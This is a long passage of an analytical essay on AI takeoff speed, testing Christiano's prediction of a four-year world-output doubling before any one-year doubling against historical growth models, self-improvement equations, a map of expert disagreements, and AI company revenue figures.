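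Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time depends heavily on how he divides up the past. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which adds a mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming (860 years) and industry (15 years). This makes the last speed-up only about fourfold, and the same method then gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years for the next doubling time. A mode that doubled output every four years would provide the intermediate doubling that Christiano expects. Hanson prefers the three-mode version because the 58-year mode seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

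### Is there time for a four-year doubling between modes?

An overnight switch from 23-year doublings to two-week doublings would fail the test, like the earlier overnight switch to one-year doublings. The first one-year doubling would finish about two weeks after the switch. That one-year period would therefore have begun almost a year before the switch, with only ordinary growth before it. So an intermediate doubling can only come from the transition between growth rates.

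In Hanson's formula, a lower p makes the transition to a new growth mode more gradual. While the new mode is small, its contribution to the growth rate is proportional to (Z/X)^p. If Z doubles every D years and X hardly changes, that contribution doubles every D/p years. For industry, D is 6.3 and p is 0.094, so the contribution doubles every 67 years. A mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and industry's p would double its contribution every 24 weeks. With farming's p, it would do so in under a week.

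In the gradual case Hanson worked through, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. Most of that growth comes at the end. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, output rises by only about 38% if the old economy grows at 3% a year, and about 54% if it grows at 6%, so it doesn't double in either case. For output to double in those four years, the new mode's contribution to growth would have to take about eleven months to double, which requires a transition about half as sharp as the one to industry.

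On Hanson's fitted curve, the industrial transition is slightly too sharp to include an intermediate doubling. Output first doubles within 150 years between about 1614 and 1764, but it rises by only 86% over the 600 years before that. DeLong's estimates and Roodman's data lead to opposite conclusions about whether the intermediate doubling occurred. The industrial transition is therefore a weak precedent for either view.

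The three-mode model fits the data closely, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smooth hyperbola. But it has about eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola needs only three. It describes two transitions between human ways of living, a very small sample for predicting a third.

Hanson tested his growth model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. The doubling time for industry was 6.4 years, almost the same as in the original fit, but the date at which industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to 2060. The pre-1900 fit predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's method for dating the next growth mode also gives a wide range of years, including 1976 and 1996.

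His full model then predicted too much growth for the twenty-first century. At the point where industry overtakes the older mode, the growth rate should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, which is 5% to 6% a year. That point was 2020, when actual growth was about 3%.

### Garfinkel's case against the curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviews the evidence for hyperbolic growth and finds very little. He traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological datasets that he considers better grounded are weak evidence against a hyperbolic trend. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend that began with farming.

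Garfinkel also estimated b from population data up to 1700. His confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so it includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. A low b is, on its own, compatible with Christiano's prediction, since the test requires b to be at most 2. But if b was 0 throughout the farming era, there would be only a single modern transition, and no long-run curve from which to predict how smooth an acceleration should be.

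Christiano replied in a comment. He accepted that population estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, and calculated how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the factor is about 100. Christiano considers this much more plausible, and in that case growth need not have accelerated during the farming era.

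He thought that losing these data should make people less certain but should not favour jumps over gradual acceleration. A sequence of exponentials has more parameters, so any particular version starts out less probable. It also fits badly after 1500, where the records are best and growth accelerated for centuries. Garfinkel replied that the records are still poor in that period. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have raised population growth after 1500, which would be weak evidence of any long-run trend.

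Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what could have caused a jump. Garfinkel listed differences between farming and industrial societies: farming societies got their energy from plants and animals, most of their people had no education, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a jump harder to explain, because separate causes would normally change at different times and produce gradual acceleration. Garfinkel thought the causes might have triggered one another. On one account, high wages and cheap coal in England made it worth inventing machines that saved labour, and this led to further invention. He admitted that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

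There was more agreement about farming. Christiano accepted that growth could jump once the food people produced became large compared with the food they found. AI Impacts found its failures in that period. Christiano added that a fast-growing automated part of the economy might overtake the rest in a similar way, but thought this unlikely to fail his test, given the growth rates involved.

By the end, Garfinkel and Christiano held fairly similar views. Garfinkel called the two readings "comparably plausible", and Christiano's answer, based on history, to whether growth will soon take off was "maybe, maybe not". In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky similarly judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

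### The twentieth-century slowdown

Recent figures are the most reliable, and they fit the curve worst. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that world output had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. With Roodman's exponent, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. The commenter suspected that the fastest growth in history was already over. Roodman's model also predicts faster growth for the years since 1990 than the world has seen.

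The slowdown makes his date of 2047 look too early. On a smooth hyperbola, the number of years left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and the growth rate. With 28 years left in 2019 and b = 0.55, growth should have been about 6.5% a year. The actual rate of 3% implies 61 years left, which moves the date to 2080. Earlier versions of the curve went out of date even sooner. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

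Falling birth rates are a likely reason for the slowdown. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Now people have fewer children as they get richer, so extra output no longer leads to more people. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether past acceleration came from the size of the economy or of the population, and expects a profound slowdown if it was population.

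Roodman isn't sure that the slowdown is permanent, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Standard economic models also produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. If investment can affect every input, growth nearly always speeds up or dies away. Christiano agrees that decades of slower growth are surprising on the smooth view, but notes that Hanson's model did not predict them either.

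If the slowdown is only a pause, a later return to Roodman's curve might be abrupt, because the growth rate the curve predicts keeps rising with output while actual growth stays at 3%. Returning today would raise growth from 3% to about 6.5%. Returning after another two doublings of output, at 23 years each, would raise it to about 14%. It would take nearly six more doublings, or about 130 years, before a sudden return meant jumping straight to one-year doublings. So even a long pause would not on its own turn the curve into a fast takeoff.

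### From past accelerations to the next one

If the estimates are roughly right, the beginning of farming was a fast takeoff on the scaled version of Christiano's test. Another fast takeoff would therefore have a precedent, although this one took thousands of years and nobody alive at the time could have noticed it. There have been only two great accelerations, which is too few to estimate how likely another fast takeoff is. Farming was probably a fast takeoff, and the other acceleration came close to the threshold.

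The historical exponent may not apply to AI. It reflects how fast people could turn output into more people and better ideas, and children take about twenty years to grow up. As AI Impacts observes, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines could do people's work. A factory can build a machine much faster than a child grows up. Machines that can do people's work could restart the feedback between output and ideas, but the population record gives no evidence on whether b would then be 0.5 or 3.

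World totals may also make past transitions look smoother than they were. Different regions took up farming and then industry at different times, so a sharp change in each region could add up to a gradual change in the total. AI could spread much faster than farming or steam power did, which would smooth the total less.

Davidson makes limited use of history in his earlier report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* One of his arguments is that someone who distrusts every detailed model still knows that growth has sped up a great deal over time, and so should give some probability to explosive growth. This is a reason to take one-year doublings seriously, but it doesn't help predict what would come just before them. Davidson guesses that a couple of the coming ratios will be 3 or 4, which would put the next acceleration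 right around the line.

Hanson's explanation of the two transitions is more useful here because the cause it proposes could operate again. In his account, growth changed sharply when the new activity could replace the old one, and gradually when each needed the other. With only two cases, this is little more than a suggestion. If it holds, the abruptness of an AI takeoff would depend on how much of the economy AI could run without waiting for slower parts, such as human labour, buildings and energy.

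## A self-improvement equation with gradual and sudden versions

The simplest models of AI takeoff leave out factories, land and human workers. They follow a single quantity, the intelligence of AI systems, as those systems take over the work of improving themselves. Bostrom's version, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

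Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with that effort. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI does more of the work itself. He uses the term "crossover" for the point where most of the effort comes from the AI.

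Ordinary software is far from the crossover. Suppose Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, and Google makes its search engine 10% faster. The change would save them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would come only about 1.0005 times as fast.

### From faster chips to an explosion

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) shows what happens when the feedback is much stronger. It starts from Moore's law, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten this to perhaps 17 months, because slow computers weren't holding them back. He then imagined that the engineers, along with everyone else in the economy, were themselves software running on the chips they made. Each doubling of chip speed would then double how fast they worked.

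In suitable units, ordinary computing speed grows as e^t, where t is calendar time. For the engineers on chips, speed depends instead on y, the amount of time they have experienced, and faster chips let them experience more of it:

dy/dt = e^y, which has the solution y = −ln(C − t)

Here the constant C is the date at which y reaches infinity. If chips were doubling in speed every 18 months when the feedback began, C would be 26 months away. Suppose output had been doubling every 23 years and then suddenly began to rise in proportion to chip speed. It would grow by only about 21% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the path would fail Christiano's test.

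Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It includes faster minds but not smarter ones, which he thought were the interesting part of the problem. Hanson objected in the comments that the model left out ingredients that even the simplest growth models usually include.

SDM's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Bostrom's rule into a similar form. SDM lets computing speed stand in for intelligence, I, and assumes that people have been improving it with a constant effort, c. Since intelligence has grown exponentially under that constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Dividing c by 1/I gives dI/dt = cI. Once an AI can improve itself, its own intelligence adds to the effort, which becomes c + I, and the equation becomes

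dI/dt = (c + I)I = cI + I²

The I² term makes growth explode. On its own, it makes each doubling take half as long as the last, as in the historical curve with b = 1.

The inference from exponential growth to falling recalcitrance is weak because effort has not been constant. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital to sustain. If effort grew as fast as intelligence, the same record would fit a constant recalcitrance. The equation would then be dI/dt = c + I (in suitable units), and self-improvement would produce exponential growth with no explosion. Similarly, in another simple model, described in a discussion of *mathematical models of progress*, intelligence grows exponentially if knowledge brings constant returns, more slowly if returns diminish, and explosively if they increase.

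### Replacing the switch with a slope

In the versions by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, self-improvement starts all at once. To represent Christiano's expectation that weaker self-improvement comes first, SDM phases the I² term in:

dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The function f is the fraction of a system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped logistic curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes one half at I_AGI, the level SDM identifies with artificial general intelligence (AGI). d sets how steep the rise is, and an infinite d gives a sudden jump from 0 to 1. s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it is available.

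If I_AGI is 3, for example, a system with an intelligence of 2 can apply 38% of it to self-improvement when d is 0.5, 12% when d is 2, and none when there is a jump. At an intelligence of 4, the figures are 62%, 88% and 100%.

SDM found that growth speeds up earlier when progress is more gradual. In one set of runs, AI reached the AGI level at t = 1.5 with d = 0.5, but only after t = 2 with a jump. SDM took this to support Christiano's claim that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff.

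The formula guarantees this result because lowering d raises f at every level below AGI. A gradual path therefore has more self-improvement in its early years as well as a smoother start. At d = 0, the formula gives f = 0.5 at every level, so AI improves itself at half strength throughout. SDM wanted d = 0 to mean no self-improvement, so the code overrides the formula and sets f to 0. Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed about "sooner" because they held different dates fixed. SDM holds the human effort and the AGI level fixed, so the gradual path must reach AGI first.

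### Recomputing the doublings

SDM also checked whether the equation could reproduce Christiano's prediction. It could with a high s, but a low d was not enough. The high-s run used s = 5, c = 1, a starting intelligence of 1 and an I_AGI of 3. Without self-improvement, intelligence doubles every ln 2, or 0.69, units of time. SDM then made what the post calls an "irresponsible assumption", treating intelligence as world output and this doubling time as 23 years, which makes one unit of time about 33 years.

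The post reports doubling times of 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year for the most gradual path, and 23 years, 23 years and about 1 year for the jump. The gradual path appears to have the intermediate doublings that Christiano expects, and the jump has none.

But these figures don't follow from the stated settings. The time to go from one level of intelligence to another is the integral of 1/(dI/dt) between them, a formula Forethought uses for equations like this. For the jump, growth is ordinary until intelligence reaches 3. Above 3, the time between two levels is proportional to the difference in ln(I/(1 + 5I)). Going from 2 to 3 takes 13.5 years, but 3 to 4 takes only half a year, so the second doubling takes 14 years instead of 23.

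An I_AGI of 4 fits the published figures much better. With that value, the jump gives doublings of 23, 23 and 0.8 years, and a gradual path with d = 0.5 gives doublings of 9.1, 3.9 and 1.2 years. SDM's run probably used a value of about 4.

Numerical integration with the stated value of 3 gives the results below.

| Path | Annual growth at the start | First three doublings (years) | Growth factor over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result |
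|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 7.3% | 7.2, 3.1, 1.0 | 2.3 | Passes |
| d = 1 | 4.9% | 10.4, 3.3, 0.9 | 2.03 | Just passes |
| d = 2 | 3.3% | 17.2, 4.3, 0.8 | 1.7 | Fails |
| Jump | 3.1% | 23, 14, 0.8 | 1.2 | Fails |

The path with d = 2 fails the test, even though both the path and its growth rate are continuous. The first one-year doubling begins when intelligence is about 3.5, and the doubling that ends at that moment, from about 1.7 to 3.5, takes 6.6 years. The path's list of doublings makes it look close to passing, with one of 4.3 years followed by one of 0.8, but the first one-year doubling begins before the 4.3-year doubling has finished. Such a list can mislead about whether a path passes because it starts from an arbitrary level.

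The steeper paths still fail when I_AGI is 4. The path with d = 0.5 still passes, with output rising by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The path with d = 1, which narrowly passed before, now fails because output rises by only about 80%. SDM's conclusion that gradual progress gives a slow takeoff holds for the most gradual path, but not for gradual progress in general.

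### Where the gradual path starts

The path with d = 0.5, which passes most easily, starts with world output growing by 7.3% a year, more than twice today's rate. AI's own efforts already account for 57% of that growth, so the crossover has happened before the run begins. On the path with d = 2, the crossover comes when intelligence is about 1.9.

Running the d = 0.5 path backwards from the starting point gives doublings of 12, 17 and then 20 years, so growth accelerates smoothly rather than jumping from 23-year doublings to a seven-year one. But growth is close to today's only when intelligence is around 0.1, a thirtieth of the AGI level. AI would therefore have been noticeably speeding up the world economy for about half a century before the run starts.

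If SDM had set the clock so that the run began with today's growth, the d = 0.5 path would have doublings of about 17, 7, 2.4 and 1 years, and would pass even more comfortably. But AI's self-improvement would have to account for over half of today's world economic growth. So the path doesn't need high starting growth to pass, but it does need AI to affect output strongly long before AGI. Christiano's view also depends on this early effect, which Yudkowsky doubts.

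The size of d is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews arguments for sudden jumps in AI capability and describes threshold effects as the most compelling. For instance, AI might become much more capable once its reasoning is coherent enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, beats simpler methods only when models are large enough, but its combined results across many tasks improve smoothly with scale. This is a reason to doubt that d is infinite, but it doesn't show whether d is 0.5 or 2, and the outcome of the test depends on which it is.

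### A jump that passes

SDM chose s = 5 because it produced the pattern sought in the post. This choice was part of the second set of values SDM tried. A smaller s changes the result for the jump.

With s = 1 and an I_AGI of 3, self-improvement still begins all at once. Growth jumps from 3% a year to 13%, because the I² term is three times as large as the ordinary term at that level. Successive doublings take 23, 16, 3.5, 1.9 and 1.0 years. Output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so this path passes easily despite the discontinuity.

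Growth explodes along the same kind of curve in both cases, so whether a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doublings depends on how far along it the jump lands. With s = 1, the jump leaves growth well short of one-year doublings, so there is time for a four-year doubling first. With s = 5, the jump takes growth to 62% a year, and the first one-year doubling starts about six weeks later, which is too soon. The dividing line is an s of about 2.8, where the jump takes growth to 33% a year.

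In the comments, SDM reported that setting s to 0.1 made takeoff much slower, even when self-improvement began fairly abruptly. SDM also suspected that people who disagree about continuity also disagree, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about how fast growth would be afterwards. Even if everyone agreed about continuity, the disagreement about speed could determine whether a path passes the test.

Speed also affects whether one project can leave the rest behind. A commenter thought the main dispute was about this rather than how long takeoff lasts. SDM replied that a single project could pull far ahead without any discontinuity if growth was so steep that a lead of a few months was enough. On the d = 0.5 path, when the leading project has an intelligence of 16, a project six months behind is at about 7. Less than half a year later, the leader's intelligence becomes infinite under the equation.

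### Delays and limits

The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, people or AIs must design, train and test the next system before it can contribute. Forethought calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and estimates that it ranges from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into a finite period, so intelligence can't become infinite by a particular date, though growth can still accelerate enormously.

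A delay before better AI contributes to self-improvement can turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. In the jump with s = 5 and an I_AGI of 3, if self-improvement at each moment depends on how intelligent AI was one year earlier, growth still leaps from 3% a year to nearly 50%. It then stays near that level for about two years, because the better systems have not yet started to contribute. The first one-year doubling begins almost three years after the leap. Output multiplies by about 3.5 over the four years before it, so the jump now passes the test, which requires a doubling. With a six-month delay the jump only just passes, as output rises by a factor of about 2.1 over the corresponding four years.

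Assuming a fixed delay favors Christiano's view, since faster AI would probably shorten the loop. In Forethought's preferred model, AI research first improves at the pace of human researchers. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the generation time, until it settles at a much faster exponential rate and eventually levels off. If output followed the same course, the result would depend on how long the acceleration lasted, as it did for the steady climb, where the dividing line was 21 months.

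The lack of an upper limit on intelligence is a much smaller problem for this test. All the paths in the table become infinite within three years of reaching the AGI level, which is impossible for output and probably for intelligence too. But the result is already settled when the first one-year doubling begins, at an intelligence between 3 and a little over 4. A limit would have to be very close to the AGI level to change the result.

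Later models put the limit much further away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows AI to become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient after it has automated AI research, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of such progress would happen in one year. Even the lower limit allows about 20 doublings of efficiency, while SDM's runs settle the test within one doubling of the AGI level.

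### Does output follow intelligence?

SDM's largest assumption is that output doubles whenever intelligence does. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) warns against confusing intelligence with output, because an intelligence explosion need not look like an explosion from outside.

The relationship between intelligence and output can by itself determine whether a path passes the test. Suppose intelligence follows the pure explosive equation, dI/dt = sI², from the start, so there is never a jump. If output is proportional to intelligence, each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, and the path passes. If output grows only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence must quadruple for output to double. Each doubling of output then takes a quarter as long as the last, which is exactly the test's threshold. With the cube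 root, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the last, and the path fails.

| If output is proportional to | Ratio of successive doubling times | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence squared | 1.4 | Passes |
| Intelligence | 2 | Passes |
| Square root of intelligence | 4 | Just passes |
| Cube root of intelligence | 8 | Fails |

A weaker link between intelligence and output gives a faster takeoff. If output responds weakly, intelligence has to be growing extremely quickly before output can double in a year. By then the intelligence explosion is nearly over, and output has grown very little in the years before.

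Output might also respond suddenly to a small improvement. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), by Martin and Eth, gives a deliberately cartoonish example. Ten times as much computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the earlier trend, but the model's economic value jumps. The weaker model can write news articles but not much more, while the stronger one can plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run companies and governments.

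Researchers mostly have evidence about the first kind of measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Martin and Eth think there may be no good evidence about how economic usefulness grows with computing power until AI is much closer to human level. So even an accurate estimate of d from test scores would not be enough to predict output.

### Two questions about takeoff

Martin and Eth's post was part of a larger project to map disagreements about AI risk. The project's model is a diagram in which boxes stand for disputed claims and arrows show which claims make others more or less likely. The model treats discontinuities and intelligence explosions as separate questions, both in relation to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do.

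A discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump in capability around the time of HLMI, caused by something other than self-improvement. One possible cause is that only a few breakthroughs remain, so each is a big step. Martin and Eth tentatively count fewer than ten as few, and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number. Another possible cause is that the other components don't work until the last one is in place. For example, someone who had done 99% of the work of copying a human brain into software would presumably have far less than 99% of a working mind.

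Spare computing hardware can make a jump in AI capability much larger, but it doesn't cause one by itself. If AI approaches human level slowly, developers can put the spare hardware to use along the way. If capability jumps for another reason, the new system can suddenly use all of it. Bostrom thought that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet or buying more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected that developers would probably have used both on the way to human level.

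An intelligence explosion is a feedback process that eventually makes progress almost vertical over a large range. In the diagram, software can produce one if three conditions hold:

- Further gains in intelligence do not become much harder to find.
- There is no ceiling just above human level.
- Progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence, and not on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

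An explosion could also happen through hardware, if AI designs better chips, more copies of the AI run on them, and those copies design even better chips. It could begin some time after HLMI arrives, following a period of slower growth that includes intermediate doublings.

Martin and Eth use the two questions to sort the main views, including an unnamed sceptic's. The last column gives their account of what would happen to economic growth.

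| View | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of around a year |
| Hanson | No | No | Doublings of weeks to months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doublings of years or longer |

In the table, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an explosion, while Hanson expects the fastest steady growth and no explosion. But the intermediate doublings in Christiano's row take around a year, which is too short to pass his own test.

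A discontinuity without an explosion is also possible, though nobody in the table expects one. For example, capability could jump once and growth could then settle at a new, constant rate. In a later comment, SDM suggested changing f so that self-improvement led to a faster exponential in this way.

The diagram links AI to the economy in a simple way. If there is an intelligence explosion, output is assumed to grow hyperbolically along with AI capability. If there isn't, output moves to a new growth mode, with a speed based largely on the growth changes that came with farming and industry. Martin and Eth say this part needs much more detail. Regulation, slow politics and cost disease (the growing share of spending on services that technology has not made cheaper) could lengthen the new doublings or cause periods of stagnation. Martin and Eth also measure the new doubling time after HLMI has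 matured, whereas Christiano's four-year doubling could come earlier, from weaker systems.

SDM's equation shows that knowing whether there is an explosion or a discontinuity isn't enough to tell whether intermediate doublings occur. The path with s = 5 and d = 2 has an explosion but no discontinuity, like Christiano's row, yet it fails his test because self-improvement is so powerful when it arrives. The jump with s = 1 has both, like Yudkowsky's row, but it passes because self-improvement is weaker. The diagram includes a question about how hard it is to improve an AI at around human level, but once the diagram predicts an explosion, the answer isn't used to set the speed of economic growth.

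## A fast-growing AI sector added to a slow-growing economy

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that steadily improving AI may barely affect world output until the last moment. This objection comes from dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows much faster and eventually takes over. The post calls it hard to draw a plausible graph in which AI raises total output well before then.

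A reply to the post works through the arithmetic. Christiano evidently wrote it, since the writer mentions the odds he gave when he first wrote about the test. He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI and people produce equal amounts, say 1 each. A year later AI produces 3, so the total has risen from 2 to 4. Four years before the doubling began, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about 1. Christiano concluded that, with a little growth in human output as well, the economy would have more than doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling began.

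### The tripling threshold

The same calculation works for any steady rate of AI growth. Let human output stay at H, and let AI output, A, multiply by g every year. World output doubles over the coming year if

gA + H = 2(A + H)

which means that A = H/(g − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was A/g⁴, so the growth factor over those four years is

(A + H) / (A/g⁴ + H)

If g is 2 or less, there is never a one-year doubling, because the total can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

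| Yearly growth factor of AI output (g) | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth factor over the previous four years, human output flat | The same, human output growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 2.85 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.12 | 1.22 |

If human output is flat, tripling every year just fails the test, because the limit is a growth factor of 2.97 a year. Human growth of 0.4% a year is enough to make tripling pass. The limit rises to 3.13 at 2% human growth and to 3.23 at 3%, so Christiano's rule of thumb is a good one.

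Faster AI growth skips the intermediate doublings because a small AI sector can then double the whole economy within a year. When AI output grows tenfold a year, AI goes from 11% of world output to more than half in a single year, and world output roughly doubles. This path has no jump, since the growth rate of AI output never changes. The objection is therefore right about any AI sector that grows much faster than threefold a year until it dominates the economy.

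Even a path with a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling gives little warning. If AI output triples each year and human output grows by 2%, AI makes up 1.3% of world output four years before the one-year doubling begins. World output then grows by 4.6% in the first year, 9% in the second, 22% in the third and 51% in the fourth. Almost two-thirds of the four-year increase comes in the last year.

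Steady AI growth that is fast enough to eventually produce one-year doublings of world output always fails Christiano's companion prediction of an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The calculation is the same with all the periods twice as long, so for the prediction to hold, AI output can grow at most about threefold every two years, or 1.7-fold a year (1.8-fold if human output grows at 2%). But a one-year doubling of world output requires AI output to more than double every year. If AI output grows threefold a year, the economy still has a four-year doubling, but enters it almost directly from ordinary growth.

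The reply mistakenly says that the threshold of three applies if AI and people are perfect complements, but the sum describes perfect substitutes. With perfect complements, the scarcer of the two would limit output, so extra AI could not make up for a shortage of people.

Another participant in the discussion tried to summarise the model with rounder numbers, in which AI is worth $9 billion, doubles every year and takes world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. These numbers don't work, because AI that only doubles every year can't double total output within a year, and it would need more than 13 years to grow from $9 billion to $100 trillion.

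### Reasons for AI growth to count for more or less

Christiano didn't expect the simple sum to hold exactly. He thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, which would imply a fast takeoff if that continued, but he saw several reasons to expect a slower one.

AI and people will probably be complements to some extent, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI would then matter earlier. Suppose world output is (√A + √H)², where A and H are what AI and people could each produce alone. AI that could produce only 1% as much as people would raise world output by 21%. If A tripled every year and H stayed flat, output would quadruple in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, whereas it would fall just short of doubling if output were A + H. The dividing line for A's annual growth factor would rise from about 3 to 5.6. This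 example assumes strong complementarity, but Christiano thinks even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.

He gives particular weight to complementarity from horizon length, the length of task AI can carry out. If AI can do an afternoon's work but not a year's, people can run the long projects and give AI the pieces. He thinks there is a significant chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

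A commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore because of Amdahl's law, but said that a slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If AI instantly does half of a job, a worker can finish at most twice as many jobs. If it does nine-tenths, the limit is ten times as many, and only full automation removes the limit. Christiano also sees plausible arguments that full automation has big advantages of its own. But if output per worker doubled across the economy over four years, that would already be an intermediate doubling. The commenter's argument is therefore strongest if AI goes from doing very little of most jobs to doing all of them in less time than that. Davidson analyzes this more formally, using a model in which AI automates the economy task by task.

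Limited capital could also slow AI growth. Computers and large training experiments are major inputs to AI research, and they won't multiply as quickly as AI workers can. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doesn't double research, especially since researchers interfere somewhat with each other's work. Christiano doesn't think any one of these effects guarantees a slow takeoff, but each means the underlying technology has to improve faster for takeoff to be fast.

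Growth in investment may slow too. Part of AI's recent growth has come from rapidly rising spending, which gets harder to multiply as it gets larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has commitments of $70.7 billion falling due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If that amount tripled every year, it would pass $17 trillion after five years, or about 15% of today's world output. Growth could easily fall below threefold a year before then. Slower growth would make a path more likely to pass the test, which depends mostly on how fast AI grows once it is already a noticeable part of the economy.

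Christiano also gives two reasons why AI growth might speed up instead. The first is that AI systems may work mostly on AI research, where very few people work now. If half of all AI work goes into AI research, AI will start to speed up its own progress when it is doing the work of millions of people rather than billions. It would then produce only about a thousandth of what people produce. If its growth rose to tenfold a year at that point, the path would fail by a wide margin, like the one in the last row of the table.

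How strongly this counts against a slow takeoff depends on how much AI research is worth. If a human AI researcher's work is worth no more than anyone else's, millions of artificial researchers would barely affect world output. But Christiano expects wages in the field to be at least ten times typical wages, and perhaps 100 times. At the higher figure, a million artificial researchers would add as much to output as 100 million ordinary workers, so output would start rising earlier. He doubts that AI companies could collect such a large share of world income in time, because wages and spending adjust slowly.

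The second is that extra AI labour may become more valuable. Running more copies of today's systems adds little to the economy, but Christiano expects adding AI workers will eventually be worth at least as much as adding human ones. Suppose effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) quadruples every year. If AI's economic value rises with the square root of effective compute, that value only doubles each year. If it later rises in proportion to effective compute, it quadruples each year, which is above the threshold, even though technical progress hasn't sped up.

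These effects could easily outweigh the difference between growth of 2.5 and 4, which is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure in the simple sum. The model is best used to show which growth rates matter, and at what size of AI sector, because it can't predict the result from the current growth rate alone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Company revenue is the easiest evidence to compare with the threshold. Anthropic published its accounts in late 2026 because it was preparing to go public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives the yearly figures, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives figures for the third quarter and the same quarter a year earlier. OpenAI has not listed its shares. Its latest quarterly figure, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*,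 comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment.

| Company and period | Revenue | Multiple of a year earlier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 12.3 | Company filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Nearly 3 | One unnamed person |

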